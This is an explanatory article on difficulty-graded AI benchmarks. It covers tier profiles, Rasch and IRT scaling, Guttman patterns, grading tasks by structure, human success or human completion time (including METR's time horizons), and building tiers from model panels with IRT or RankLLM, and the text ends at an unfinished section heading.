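# Difficulty-graded benchmarks: testing the difficulty gradient and whether models specialise by tier

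## What is a difficulty-graded benchmark?

A difficulty-graded benchmark is a test for AI models that sorts its questions into grades, from easy to hard, and gives a separate score for each grade. Most benchmarks give only a single score, the share of all questions a model answered correctly. Designers of graded benchmarks expect scores to fall as the questions get harder.

LadderBench, a small public example, has 150 multiple-choice questions in five levels of 30. Level 1, "easy", includes 7 + 8. Level 3, "intermediate", includes old puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, such as the one about the price of a bat and a ball. Level 5, "expert", includes a question about how many zeros are at the end of 100!, the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to 100. Each question has four options, so random guessing gets about 25% right at every level. An item is a single question or task, and a tier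 is a group of items with the same difficulty label, such as a level in LadderBench. A model's tier profile is its accuracy in each tier, read as a set rather than averaged.

The profile matters because very different models can share an average. Suppose two models each answer 105 of LadderBench's 150 items correctly, which is 70%:

| Correct answers out of 30 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Total |
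|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 | 30 | 30 | 8 | 7 | 105 |
| Model B | 27 | 24 | 21 | 18 | 15 | 105 |

Model A answers every question correctly up to level 3, but above that it does no better than guessing, which would get seven or eight out of 30 right. Model B makes some mistakes even on easy questions but still solves half of the expert ones. A is therefore the better choice for simple questions and B for hard ones, which you can't tell from the average.

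Real models differ in this way too. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, had 17 open-weight models grade students' short science answers. They then sorted the answers into five bins by difficulty, which they estimated from how often the models graded each answer correctly. On one of two datasets, Qwen3.5-9B graded 50.8% of the answers correctly and OpenChat-3.5 44.6%, but in the hardest bin OpenChat-3.5 got 15.9% right and Qwen3.5-9B 4.1%. This is weaker evidence that OpenChat-3.5 is good at grading hard answers than it looks, because there were five possible labels and picking one at random would have been right 20% of the time, more often than either model was in that bin. The hardest bin is also made up, by construction, of answers that most of the 17 models graded wrongly, so a model will look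 good there if its mistakes merely differ from the others'.

LadderBench's makers expect scores to decline roughly steadily from level 1 to level 5, and they read a higher score on level 5 than on level 4 as a sign of noise or a badly calibrated level. Noise is plausible because each level has only 30 items. One item is worth 3.3 percentage points, and for a model with a true accuracy of 50%, the standard error (the typical size of the error from luck alone) is about nine points. But the levels also differ in subject. Level 3 contains reading comprehension, while level 4 is largely multi-step mathematics and number sequences, so a model that is strong in mathematics and weak in reading could score higher on level 4 than on level 3 even without noise.

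### What "hard" can mean

Whoever assigns tier labels has to decide what "hard" means. A task can be structurally hard, with more steps, deeper nesting or more objects to keep track of. It can be hard for people, as measured by their ratings, success rates or time taken. Or it can be hard for AI models, which researchers estimate by looking at which models solve it. A task can be hard in one of these ways without being hard in the others.

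Structure is the easiest to control, because a designer can add steps or nesting a little at a time. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tests models on sentences with clauses nested inside one another, at five levels of complexity. On easy questions about plausible sentences, the accuracy of models that answer directly fell as expected, from 97.2% at level 1 to 62.6% at level 5, while that of models that reason at length before answering rose from 80.0% to 87.5%. On hard questions, both groups declined. Meaning also affected difficulty, since the models that answer directly scored only 32.5% on easy questions at level 5 when the sentences were implausible.

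Difficulty for people and difficulty for models can differ even more widely. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models, ranging from Llama 2 to GPT-5, 667 questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination, each with results from more than 300 medical students. Of the third of the questions that students found hardest, 70.4% were solved by over 90% of the models, compared with 75.6% of the whole set, so a question's difficulty for students was almost no help in predicting whether models would solve it. The rank correlation between human and model difficulty (1 for identical orderings, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.13. The highest correlation among the four subjects was 0.39, on SAT mathematics.

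That figure is low partly because of a ceiling effect. When nearly every model solves nearly every question, there is little variation left to correlate. Recall probably explains much of the rest, since a fact that few students remember is no harder for a model whose training text states it many times. The opposite mismatch was rare. In every subject, at most 1.3% of the questions that students found easiest were missed by more than half of the models.

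*The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, found a looser version of the same pattern. It groups the puzzles by how many of three human judgments were correct. Aya Expanse 32B solved 17.8% of the puzzles with no correct judgments and 46.8% of those with three, though some smaller models improved unevenly across the groups. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles with no correct judgments, and a manual inspection found no single cause.

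In chess, human and structural difficulty interact. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) uses puzzle ratings from the website Lichess, which treats each puzzle as an opponent that wins when a player fails to solve it. A rise of 200 rating points multiplied the language models' odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 0.72 on puzzles of one or two moves, and by 0.45 on puzzles of three to five. Under the standard Elo formula for chess ratings, the same rise would multiply a human player's odds by about 0.32. Human ratings put the puzzles in a useful order for models, but the same rise in rating lowers models' odds less than humans', especially on short puzzles.

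Other comparisons of human and model difficulty give mixed results. *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* (2026) reports moderate correlations between human-derived difficulty and model accuracy on programming, chess and mathematics problems, but *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) finds no reliable link between how well human markers agreed on short answers and how well models marked them.

Models also differ in which problems are hard for them. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) compared the relative difficulty of individual puzzles for people and for GPT, Claude and Gemini models. The average correlation with people ranged from 0.59 for GPT to 0.72 for Claude, and correlations between the models were similar. On sudoku, the correlation with people was 0.76 for Claude and 0.17 for GPT, with wide uncertainty around both. Difficulty ratings derived from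 model results therefore depend on the panel, the set of models tested, and a different panel may rank the same problems differently.

### The Rasch model

To say how hard an item is for a given model, researchers need a scale that holds both. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing, supplies one by estimating item difficulty and test-taker ability together from right and wrong answers. Its simplest member is the Rasch model, which bears the name of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It gives each test-taker one number, ability, and each item one number, difficulty. The chance of a right answer depends only on the gap between them:

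P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

A model of ability 0 has an 88% chance of answering an item of difficulty −2 correctly, because the gap is 2, exp(−2) is about 0.135, and 1/1.135 is about 0.88. On an item of difficulty 0, the gap is 0 and the chance is 50%. On an item of difficulty 2, the gap is −2, exp(2) is about 7.39, and 1/8.39 gives a chance of about 12%. The predictions depend only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would not change them. Analysts therefore fix the scale by convention; *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026), for instance, sets the average difficulty to zero.

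A second model, of ability 1, does better on all three items, but by unequal amounts:

| Chance of a right answer | Difficulty −2 | Difficulty 0 | Difficulty 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability 0 | 88% | 50% | 12% |
| Ability 1 | 95% | 73% | 27% |
| Lead of the stronger model | 7 points | 23 points | 15 points |

In the bottom row, the stronger model's lead is largest on items of medium difficulty only because the curve flattens towards 0% and 100%. Each model here has a single ability, so the uneven lead doesn't show that the stronger model specialises in those items. To specialise in a tier, a model must do better there, relative to other models, than its overall ability predicts.

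Richer versions of IRT add parameters for each item. Discrimination multiplies the gap between ability and difficulty, which sets the steepness of the item's curve. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains that discrimination determines how sharply the item separates test-takers of nearby ability. A guessing floor sets a minimum chance of success, such as 25% on a question with four options. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found that items tend to keep their floors from one language to another.

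All of this assumes that the model with the higher ability has the higher predicted chance of success on every item, with or without discrimination, as Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*. Their data contain clear exceptions. Two 70-billion-parameter models, OpenBuddy and Smaug, differed by only seven correct answers on 5,761 items, yet OpenBuddy was better at putting adjectives in order and Smaug at logical deduction. Such differences need not come from skill. On 250 items about humorous misspellings of names, two variants of Mistral 7B differed by only four correct answers, but one led by about 30 points where the correct option was A and the other by about 35 where it was C.

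Followers of Rasch treat such misfits as information about the test. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, describe the tradition's central requirement as invariance, which means that the instrument should work the same way whoever takes part. When they calibrated a ten-item survey on hate speech with language models in place of people, two of the items changed rank. For a graded benchmark, invariance would mean that the items keep their order of difficulty whichever models take the test. Researchers who build tiers by fitting IRT to a panel of models rely on this invariance.

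### The Guttman pattern

The psychometrician Louis Guttman described a stricter ideal that involves no probabilities. In a Guttman pattern, anyone who solves a hard item also solves every easier one. *MOOCs Meet Measurement Theory* (He, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with counting, addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. A pupil who scores 3 can count, add and subtract but cannot multiply or divide, so the score alone determines which items the pupil got right. On a benchmark that followed this pattern, each model would solve every item up to some difficulty and fail all the harder ones, and a stronger model would solve everything that a weaker one solves.

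Real answers only approximate this, because success near the limit of one's ability is partly luck. In the Rasch model, a test-taker of ability 0 fails an item of difficulty −2 but solves one of difficulty 2 about 1.4% of the time (0.12 × 0.12, if the two answers are independent). With difficulties of −0.5 and 0.5, the figure is 14%. Linacre writes in *No non-extreme persons/items*, a help page for Rasch software, that the closer together items are in difficulty, the more disorder the data contain. Guessing and items that draw on different skills add to the disorder.

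Some disorder is useful. Linacre points out that a perfect Guttman pattern shows which item is harder but not by how much, and that the Rasch model needs some randomness to work out how far apart the items are in difficulty.

Guttman allowed for errors. The coefficient of reproducibility, as He and colleagues define it, is 1 minus the share of responses that are out of place, and by convention a scale passes at 0.90. On LadderBench that would permit an average of 15 misplaced answers per model. Counting misplaced answers can be awkward because the line between success and failure can sometimes go in more than one place. Suppose a model's results on four items, from easiest to hardest, are right, wrong, right, wrong. Placing the line after either the first or the third item leaves one error. The usual remedy is to place it by total score, which here means after the second item. Linacre's *Stochastic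 Guttman Order* (1992) argues that this rule leads directly to the Rasch model, which is in effect a Guttman pattern with chance built in.

### Stronger models and larger models

The Guttman pattern also rules out reversals, where a smaller or weaker model answers an item correctly and a larger or stronger one gets it wrong. The Rasch model allows reversals to happen by chance alone. If two models have abilities of 0 and 1 and an item has difficulty 0, a reversal occurs about 13% of the time (0.50 × 0.27).

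Three questions remain for the evidence on graded benchmarks. Is there a difficulty gradient, meaning that accuracy falls from easier tiers to harder ones by more than chance would produce? Do models specialise by tier, or does a single ability account for each model's profile? Do reversals reflect anything beyond luck, and if so, what?

People often put the last question in terms of size, meaning the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Outsiders do not know that count for many leading models. Some AI companies no longer disclose it, and OpenAI stopped with GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*. Developers have also become less open in general. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that their average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40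 in 2025, though the 2025 index used a revised set of indicators.

Outside estimates of model size are rough. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* uses speed and price to estimate that GPT-4o has about 200 billion parameters, which could easily be off by a factor of two. Bojie Li of Pine AI instead inferred size from how many facts a model can recall. According to the commentator Alan D. Thompson, this gave about 9.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5, with a 90% interval from 3.2 to 28.7 trillion. About a tenth of Li's questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, and correcting for these and for a scoring fault lowers the estimates substantially.

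Studies therefore often compare weaker models with stronger ones, judging strength by results. Sachdeva and Boudol, for example, compared 33 models against an index of general capability. But strength is a poor proxy for size. In the grading study by Cong and colleagues, Qwen3.5-4B beat the larger Qwen3.5-9B on one dataset, 53.8% to 50.8%, and lost to it on the other, 47.0% to 51.8%. A reversal between a weaker and a stronger model is evidence about size only if both parameter counts are public.

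## How are tasks graded from their structure or from human performance?

Designers can grade tasks without using AI results. They can vary the structure of the tasks, ask experts to rate them, or record how many people solve each one and how long they take.

### Structural parameters

A puzzle generator is a program that writes puzzles according to settings such as grid size or the number of clues. A designer can aim for harder puzzles by changing a setting, and each new puzzle takes almost no effort to produce. Fresh puzzles also keep models from relying on memorised answers. Structural grading can also use how close the answer options are to each other. *Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2024) reports that the hardest questions in MedConceptsQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about medical codes, are those whose four options lie closest together in the hierarchy of codes.

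The setting may not control the difficulty. In *NOLLI*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) present a benchmark of 7,500 logic puzzles in English and Korean. Ten of its 15 puzzle types are in both languages and five are only in Korean, which makes 25 tasks, each with 100 easy, 100 medium and 100 hard items. For each type, they picked an obvious measure of size, such as the number of variables or text length. This measure grew from the easy tier to the hard one in only 8 of the 15 types. It stayed fixed or changed irregularly in five and shrank in two.

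Kinship and English cipher puzzles are among the types that shrank from easy to hard, so grading them by the number of relationships or letters would have reversed the tiers. In a kinship puzzle, the model reads a conversation about a family photograph and has to find the Korean term for one of the relatives. Easy puzzles involve a chain of four or five relationships and hard ones only two or three, yet the accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash fell from 77% to 31%. The hard conversations contain 112 lines of distracting talk instead of 15, and their answers more often depend on fine distinctions between close relatives. In the cipher puzzles, the text to decode shrinks from 20–24 letters to 6–10, but the hard puzzles apply a second cipher on top of the first, and accuracy fell from 75% to 23%.

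Choi and colleagues therefore tuned the settings against a model's results. They had Gemini 3 Flash attempt 100 puzzles per tier and adjusted each generator until the model solved 65–85% of the easy puzzles, 40–60% of the medium ones and 15–35% of the hard ones, with at least ten percentage points between neighbouring tiers. In sudoku, for example, the grid stays at nine by nine, but the number of filled cells drops from 41 to 38 to 33. Gemini solved 81%, 52% and 23% of the English sudoku puzzles in those tiers. For puzzles that translate directly, the researchers tuned the English version and copied its settings to the Korean one. Of the 75 tiers, 72 fell within their bands. The other three were Korean tiers with copied settings, which were 2 to 7 points too easy.

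NOLLI's labels are therefore only partly structural. The settings produce the puzzles, but one model's accuracy determines which settings count as hard. Tuning settings this way also takes more computation than choosing them by hand. The 51 tiers that the researchers tuned directly needed at least 5,100 model answers, plus those for every setting they tried and rejected.

This kind of tuning can make the tiers look better calibrated than they are, because the researchers stopped adjusting each tier once it landed in its band, and some tiers will have landed there partly by luck. To check, they generated 50 new puzzles per tier for eight tasks drawn from six of the puzzle types. All eight tasks kept the order of easy, medium and hard, and 20 of the 24 tiers stayed in their bands. The other four missed by at most seven points, which is roughly the standard error for 50 puzzles. The remaining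 tasks have not been checked this way.

The bands depend heavily on the choice of model. When the researchers retuned the English cipher puzzles so that DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 82%, 55% and 21% of the easy, medium and hard tiers, Gemini 3 Flash solved 73%, 11% and 6% of the same puzzles. The order held, but for Gemini the medium tier was nearly as hard as the hard one. The researchers retuned four tasks for each of two other models, and in seven of the eight resulting sets of tiers, the order held for every model they tried. The exception was a set of Korean cipher puzzles on which Qwen3.5-27B scored 11%, 18% and 0%.

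The difficulty order also held for most of the models not used in the tuning. Among the 12 that scored above 3% overall, accuracy fell from easy to hard in 255 of 300 model-task pairs. One clear exception was Claude Opus 4.8 on the kinship puzzles, where it solved 59% of the easy tier, 54% of the medium and 77% of the hard. This may be because the hard puzzles have shorter chains, which leave less work for a model that can ignore the distracting talk.

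### Expert labels

Most benchmarks have no generator, so their designers often grade difficulty by judgment. Ding and colleagues describe several schemes. In GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, each question's difficulty score is the average of two experts' ratings on a four-point scale. MATH, a collection of competition-style problems, has five levels. LingOly, a set of linguistics puzzles, also has five, based on how closely the language resembles English and how complex the reasoning is. OlympicArena has three levels, which language models assign instead of people.

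The main drawback of expert ratings is the time they take. At ten minutes a rating, two ratings for each of 500 questions would take 167 hours, and few people are qualified to rate graduate-level questions. The ratings are also coarse, because two raters on a four-point scale can produce only seven different averages. An average of 2.5 could mean that the raters nearly agreed (2 and 3) or that one found the question trivial and the other very hard (1 and 4).

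Researchers should therefore report how often raters agree, after allowing for chance. Suppose two experts each sort 100 questions into easy, medium and hard, and give the same label to 60. If each expert used the three labels equally often, they would agree on about 33 questions even by labelling at random. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that is possible:

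kappa = (0.60 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.40

A kappa of 1 means the raters agree perfectly, and 0 means they agree no more than expected by chance. For ordered labels, a weighted kappa penalises a disagreement between easy and hard more than one between easy and medium. Even a kappa of 1 would show only that the raters share an idea of difficulty, and different tasks may be difficult for models.

Counting the steps in a worked solution gives raters something more definite to agree on. But the count describes one solution, and a solver may know a shorter one. Adding the whole numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time takes 99 additions, while the formula 100 × 101 / 2 takes one multiplication and one division. A count also gives every step the same weight and leaves out the work of finding the relevant information, so it would have misgraded NOLLI's kinship puzzles.

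Some benchmarks don't grade difficulty on a single scale. ConsisEval pairs each easy question with a harder one built from it. This requires judging only which question in a pair is harder, but it doesn't rank questions from different pairs against each other. ADeLe uses written rubrics to rate each item separately on each kind of demand, such as knowledge or reasoning.

### Human results

Records of people's attempts at a task replace opinions about difficulty with evidence. They are often free, because contests and puzzle websites have already collected them. Ding and colleagues used such records to build Easy2Hard-Bench, an early attempt to give each item a continuous difficulty rating instead of a tier. It covers six datasets, but only three of them use results from people:

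| Items | Evidence of difficulty | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics contests (AMC, AIME, HMMT) | Share of students who solved each problem | IRT |
| Codeforces programming problems | Contestants' submissions and ratings | Glicko-2 |
| Lichess chess puzzles | Ratings of players and puzzles | Glicko-2 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic), ARC (science), Winogrande (common sense) | Answers from thousands of language models on a public leaderboard | IRT |

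The share of students who solve a problem is a poor measure of difficulty on its own, because different contests attract different students. A problem that 40% of students solve in an elite contest is probably harder than one that 40% solve in a contest open to any school. Item response theory (IRT) can adjust for these differences if something links the groups, such as shared problems or a sound assumption about the students' abilities.

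Ding and colleagues found that the Rasch model worked best on their data, either as it stands or with a guessing floor *c* added:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

With *c* at 0.25, a test-taker with a 12% chance of answering correctly under the plain Rasch model has a 34% chance (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.12). Without the floor set by *c*, lucky guesses would make hard multiple-choice items look easier than they are.

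People on Codeforces and Lichess improve with practice, so it would be wrong to treat each person's ability as fixed. Glicko-2, a rating system for games, updates ratings over time. Each attempt counts as a match between the person and the problem, and a more surprising result changes the problem's rating more. Under the simpler Elo formula, a player rated 1500 has a 24% chance of solving a puzzle rated 1700, and a player rated 1900 has a 76% chance. A success by the weaker player therefore lowers the puzzle's rating about three times as much as a success by the stronger player. Glicko-2 also measures how uncertain each rating is, which decreases as results accumulate, and how erratic a player's performance is.

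The researchers then rescaled every rating to lie between 0 and 1. A contest problem about two people frosting cupcakes at different speeds received 0.134, and one about the greatest number of distinct integers in a 16-by-16 table received 0.784. Some ratings are very uncertain. One simple Codeforces problem has a rating of 0.062 with an uncertainty of 0.122, about twice the rating. The common scale can also mislead, because a 0.5 in chess and a 0.5 in mathematics come from different people doing different tasks and are not necessarily equally hard.

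For the three datasets with ratings from language models, Ding and colleagues checked whether people agreed with the ratings. They showed 50 participants pairs of problems and asked which was harder, with five people judging each pair. The majority chose the problem with the higher rating in 94% of pairs from GSM8K, 74% from ARC and 73% from Winogrande, where guessing would give 50%. With only about 100 pairs per dataset, the last two figures could easily be off by five points. Many participants said the ARC and Winogrande problems were hard to compare but the GSM8K problems were not, probably because the amount of work in an arithmetic problem is easier to see. The lower agreement on ARC and Winogrande may therefore reflect people's uncertainty as much as errors in the ratings.

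The researchers did not run this check on the contest, programming and chess ratings, which already came from human results. They also tried GPT-4 Turbo as a judge on a larger set of pairs. Its judgments matched the ratings in only 62% of ARC pairs and 60% of Winogrande pairs, and did not closely match the human judgments either. These results are a reason for caution about benchmarks such as OlympicArena, whose labels come from language models, although GPT-4 Turbo is now an old model.

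Continuous ratings let researchers draw their own tier boundaries. When Ding and colleagues cut each dataset into equal thirds, the accuracy of six models of the time generally fell from the easy third to the hard one, though Claude 3 Opus did unusually well on the harder chess puzzles. Ding and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on mathematics problems from one narrow band of rated difficulty at a time. The gains tended to be largest on test problems of similar difficulty, and training on the hardest problems generalised worse than training on a mixture.

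A difficulty rating based on human results can be accurate and still be a poor guide to how models perform, as the results on medical licensing questions showed. The rating also depends on what those people have studied. A chess pattern that every club player studies will get a low rating even if finding it from scratch takes long calculation.

### Human completion time

Human success rates are a less useful measure of difficulty when tasks are long, because few people will attempt a day's programming for a study, and most of the professionals who do may succeed. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) instead graded tasks by how long they take people, and used these times to express a model's ability as a "time horizon". METR, the non-profit AI evaluator where they work, has continued the measurements.

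METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as possible. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that each task typically gets about four attempts. METR discards the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less affected by one very slow person than an ordinary average. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. For 29% of the 228 tasks in the suite the paper analysed, METR had no usable timings and relied on an expert's estimate.

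Each model then attempts every task several times, and a program scores the results. METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures, with *t* as the human time in minutes:

log(P / (1 − P)) = a − b × log₂(t)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. Each doubling of human time lowers it by *b*, and *a* reflects the model's general strength. The 50% time horizon is the value of *t* at which P is one half. The left side is then zero, so log₂(t) = a/b. For a made-up model with *a* = 4.2 and *b* = 0.6, that gives log₂(t) = 7, or a horizon of 128 minutes:

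| Human time | log₂ of minutes | Log-odds | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 minutes | 4 | 1.8 | 86% |
| 128 minutes | 7 | 0 | 50% |
| 1,024 minutes (17 hours) | 10 | −1.8 | 14% |

The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. At 80%, this model's horizon is about 26 minutes. If *b* is the same for every model, the curve is, up to a change of scale, the Rasch model with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty.

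A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks rather than how long a model works, which is usually several times less than a person would need. A model with a two-hour horizon does not necessarily have an even chance of success on each two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Tasks that take people about the same time can evidently differ greatly in difficulty for a model.

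Nguyen and Fithian tested how closely a task's difficulty for AI matches the time it takes humans. They estimated difficulty from the results of 26 models, using an IRT model that allows a nonlinear relationship with human time. Longer tasks were clearly harder for models over the whole suite, but the relationship was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. A benchmark with tiers of 2–8 and 8–30 minutes might therefore show almost no gradient, even if its timings were perfect. Equal multiples of human time also don't represent equal gains in ability. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes much less improvement than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

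Nguyen and Fithian's curved version predicted success on held-out tasks better than the straight line on all 12 measures, with most of the improvement coming from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The straight line still does little harm to comparisons between models. Their estimates of each model's ability, converted to METR's scale, were almost identical to METR's own. METR's figures therefore appear to measure ability on these tasks well, even where the conversion into human minutes is doubtful. Outside software, the link between time and difficulty can be much weaker, as it was for tasks on understanding video.

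Time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, according to METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Models did less well on METR's tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

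Critics object that the longest tasks, which matter most for the newest models, are few and that their human completion times are poorly measured. Timing people on these tasks is expensive, since four attempts at an eight-hour task can take 32 hours of professional work. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more (METR, 2026). As models solve more of a suite, fewer tasks remain for finding their limit, and small choices in the analysis matter more. METR (2026) explains in a note on its methods that correcting one mistake in the curve fitting lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

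METR accepts much of this. From May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the suite it was then using, and its November update added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. To test how much the results depend on the longest times, it capped task length at eight hours, which it says lowers the 50% horizons by only 10–15%. It also thinks more elaborate statistical models are unlikely to move the results outside their published margins of error. Those checks concern the older suite. The newer horizons need their own check because, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, human time may not predict difficulty for much longer tasks as it has so far.

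Noise in the human timings affects the trend less than it affects individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while the horizons' margins of error widened by 14%. If the timings were all off in the same direction by as much as people typically differ, every horizon would shift up or down by a factor of 2.3. METR also discards failed attempts, which lowers the horizons. If three people give up on a task and one finishes in an hour, an hour is probably too low an estimate of the task's length. Taking failures into account raised the horizons by 28–47%.

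The times are also biased in the other direction when applied to ordinary work. METR acknowledges that the people it times start with little context and so probably take longer than someone who already knows the project. This affects what a horizon of 27 hours means in practice more than it affects the order of the tasks.

A bias that grew with task length would be more serious, because it could change the trend. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, their times would understate how long those tasks take a typical professional, and recent progress would look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the public data and has asked METR for the information needed.

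## How are tiers built from models' own results?

Designers can also run a panel of AI models on the items and grade each item by which models solve it. This takes little extra work, because benchmark makers usually run the models anyway, and it directly measures difficulty for models.

Models' results can also expose difficulty labels that don't work. For *MS-Exam-Gen*, Basit, Hanif and Shafique (2026) had a language model write 3,058 multiple-choice questions about MRI scans in multiple sclerosis, at four intended difficulty levels. Twelve other models then averaged 81.3% on the easy questions, 78.8% on the medium, 77.7% on the hard and 79.3% on the "very hard", so the intended levels hardly separated the questions. Basit and colleagues instead measure a question's difficulty by how many models miss it.

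CMiLBench, a benchmark in Tibetan, Mongolian and Uyghur, turns such counts into tiers. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity in Unity, Theory in Practice*, ran 14 models on it and set these cut-offs for tasks with right and wrong answers:

| Models correct, out of 14 | 0–2 | 3–5 | 6–8 | 9–11 | 12–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier | Very hard | Hard | Medium | Easy | Very easy |

For translation, reading comprehension and open questions, they used the models' average score in place of the count.

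Counting how many of 14 models solve an item gives only a rough measure of its difficulty. If half of all existing models could solve an item, a random panel of 14 would put it in the medium tier only 58% of the time. Guessing also distorts the counts. If all 14 models guess on a four-option question, they will get 3.5 right answers on average, and if they guess independently, the item has only a 28% chance of being rated "very hard". Multiple-choice items that get this rating are more likely to have a tempting wrong option, or a mistake in the answer key, than to be merely obscure.

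### Fitting IRT to a panel

A raw count of how many models solve a problem doesn't account for how strong the tested models are. The share of students who solve a contest problem has the same limitation, and item response theory (IRT) can correct for it in both cases.

The fit starts from a response matrix, a table with a row for each model, a column for each item, and a 1 or 0 in each cell for a right or wrong answer. The analyst then chooses the type of curve to fit to each item. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) uses the version with discrimination, in which each item's curve has its own steepness.

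Neither the abilities nor the item parameters are known, so the program alternates between estimating each. It starts with rough values, holds the item parameters fixed, and finds the ability for each model that makes its answers most probable. Then it holds the abilities fixed and finds the best difficulty and discrimination for each item. After each round it resets the scale, for example so that the abilities have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. It stops when the estimates barely change between rounds. The result may not be the best solution, so it is worth trying several starting points.

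To place a new item on the old scale, the analyst gives it to the panel and repeats only the item step, keeping the abilities at their old values. In the Rasch model, the new item's difficulty is the value at which the expected number of right answers equals the actual number. Suppose four models have abilities of −1, 0, 1 and 2, and one of them solves the new item. At a difficulty of 1.9, their chances of solving it are 5%, 13%, 29% and 52%, which add up to about one right answer, so the estimate is 1.9. If two of them solve it, the estimate is 0.5. Two right answers from a panel with abilities of 1, 2, 3 and 4 would instead give an estimate of 2.5. If the old models are no longer available, new models can replace them after answering enough of the old items for their abilities to be estimated on the same scale.

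In this example it makes no difference which of the four models solves the item. If every model answers every item, the Rasch model ranks the items in the same order as the raw counts and changes only the distances between them. A discrimination parameter is needed to distinguish an item that only the strongest models solve from one that only the weakest solve. The first item gets a steep curve and a well-defined difficulty, while the second gets a flat curve, because higher ability doesn't help, and its difficulty means very little.

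Flat curves can be common. Takayama and Shimizu fitted their model to MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and found that 121 of the 270 high school mathematics questions had a discrimination of zero, compared with 5 of the 193 in high school government and politics. A pass count would put each of the 121 mathematics questions in a tier as if its difficulty were as clear as any other question's.

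### RankLLM

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RankLLM*, propose an alternative that has no curves to fit. It gives every item a difficulty score and every model a competence score, and calculates each from the other:

- An item's difficulty is the sum, over the models that failed it, of each model's competence divided by the number of items that model failed.
- A model's competence is the sum, over the items it solved, of each item's difficulty divided by the number of models that solved it.

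The program applies the two rules in turn until the scores stop changing. In each round it also adds the same small amount to every score, which guarantees that the scores converge to a single set of values. Google's original method for ranking web pages worked similarly.

Failures by strong models therefore count for more. Suppose one model has a competence of 0.06 and failed 1,000 items, while another has a competence of 0.02 and failed 4,000. The stronger model adds 0.00006 to the difficulty of each item it failed, and the weaker one adds 0.000005, a twelfth as much.

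Zhang and colleagues ran 30 models on six benchmarks and asked 20 people which question was harder in each of 70 pairs. The majority agreed with RankLLM on 63 pairs, with raw failure counts on 44, and with the Rasch model on 35, which is no better than chance. All the models answered all the questions, so the Rasch model should have ordered the questions just as the failure counts did. Tied counts may explain part of the gap, but something probably went wrong in the IRT fits, which makes this weak evidence against IRT. Agreement with people is also an indirect test of a method meant to measure difficulty for models, since difficulty for people and difficulty for models often differ.

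RankLLM has two weaknesses that follow from its rules. First, if an item's answer key is wrong, strong models will be marked wrong and weak ones will sometimes match the key by luck, so the item will look very hard. An IRT model with a discrimination parameter would give that item a flat curve instead. Second, RankLLM makes no allowance for guessing, although several of the benchmarks are multiple-choice. It ranks Qwen2-0.5B, which answered 20.2% of questions correctly, above DeepSeek-Chat-Lite, which answered 30.5% correctly, because the Qwen model solved 5.5% of the hard questions and the DeepSeek model solved 2.4%. Lucky guesses could easily produce a difference of that size.

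### Circularity

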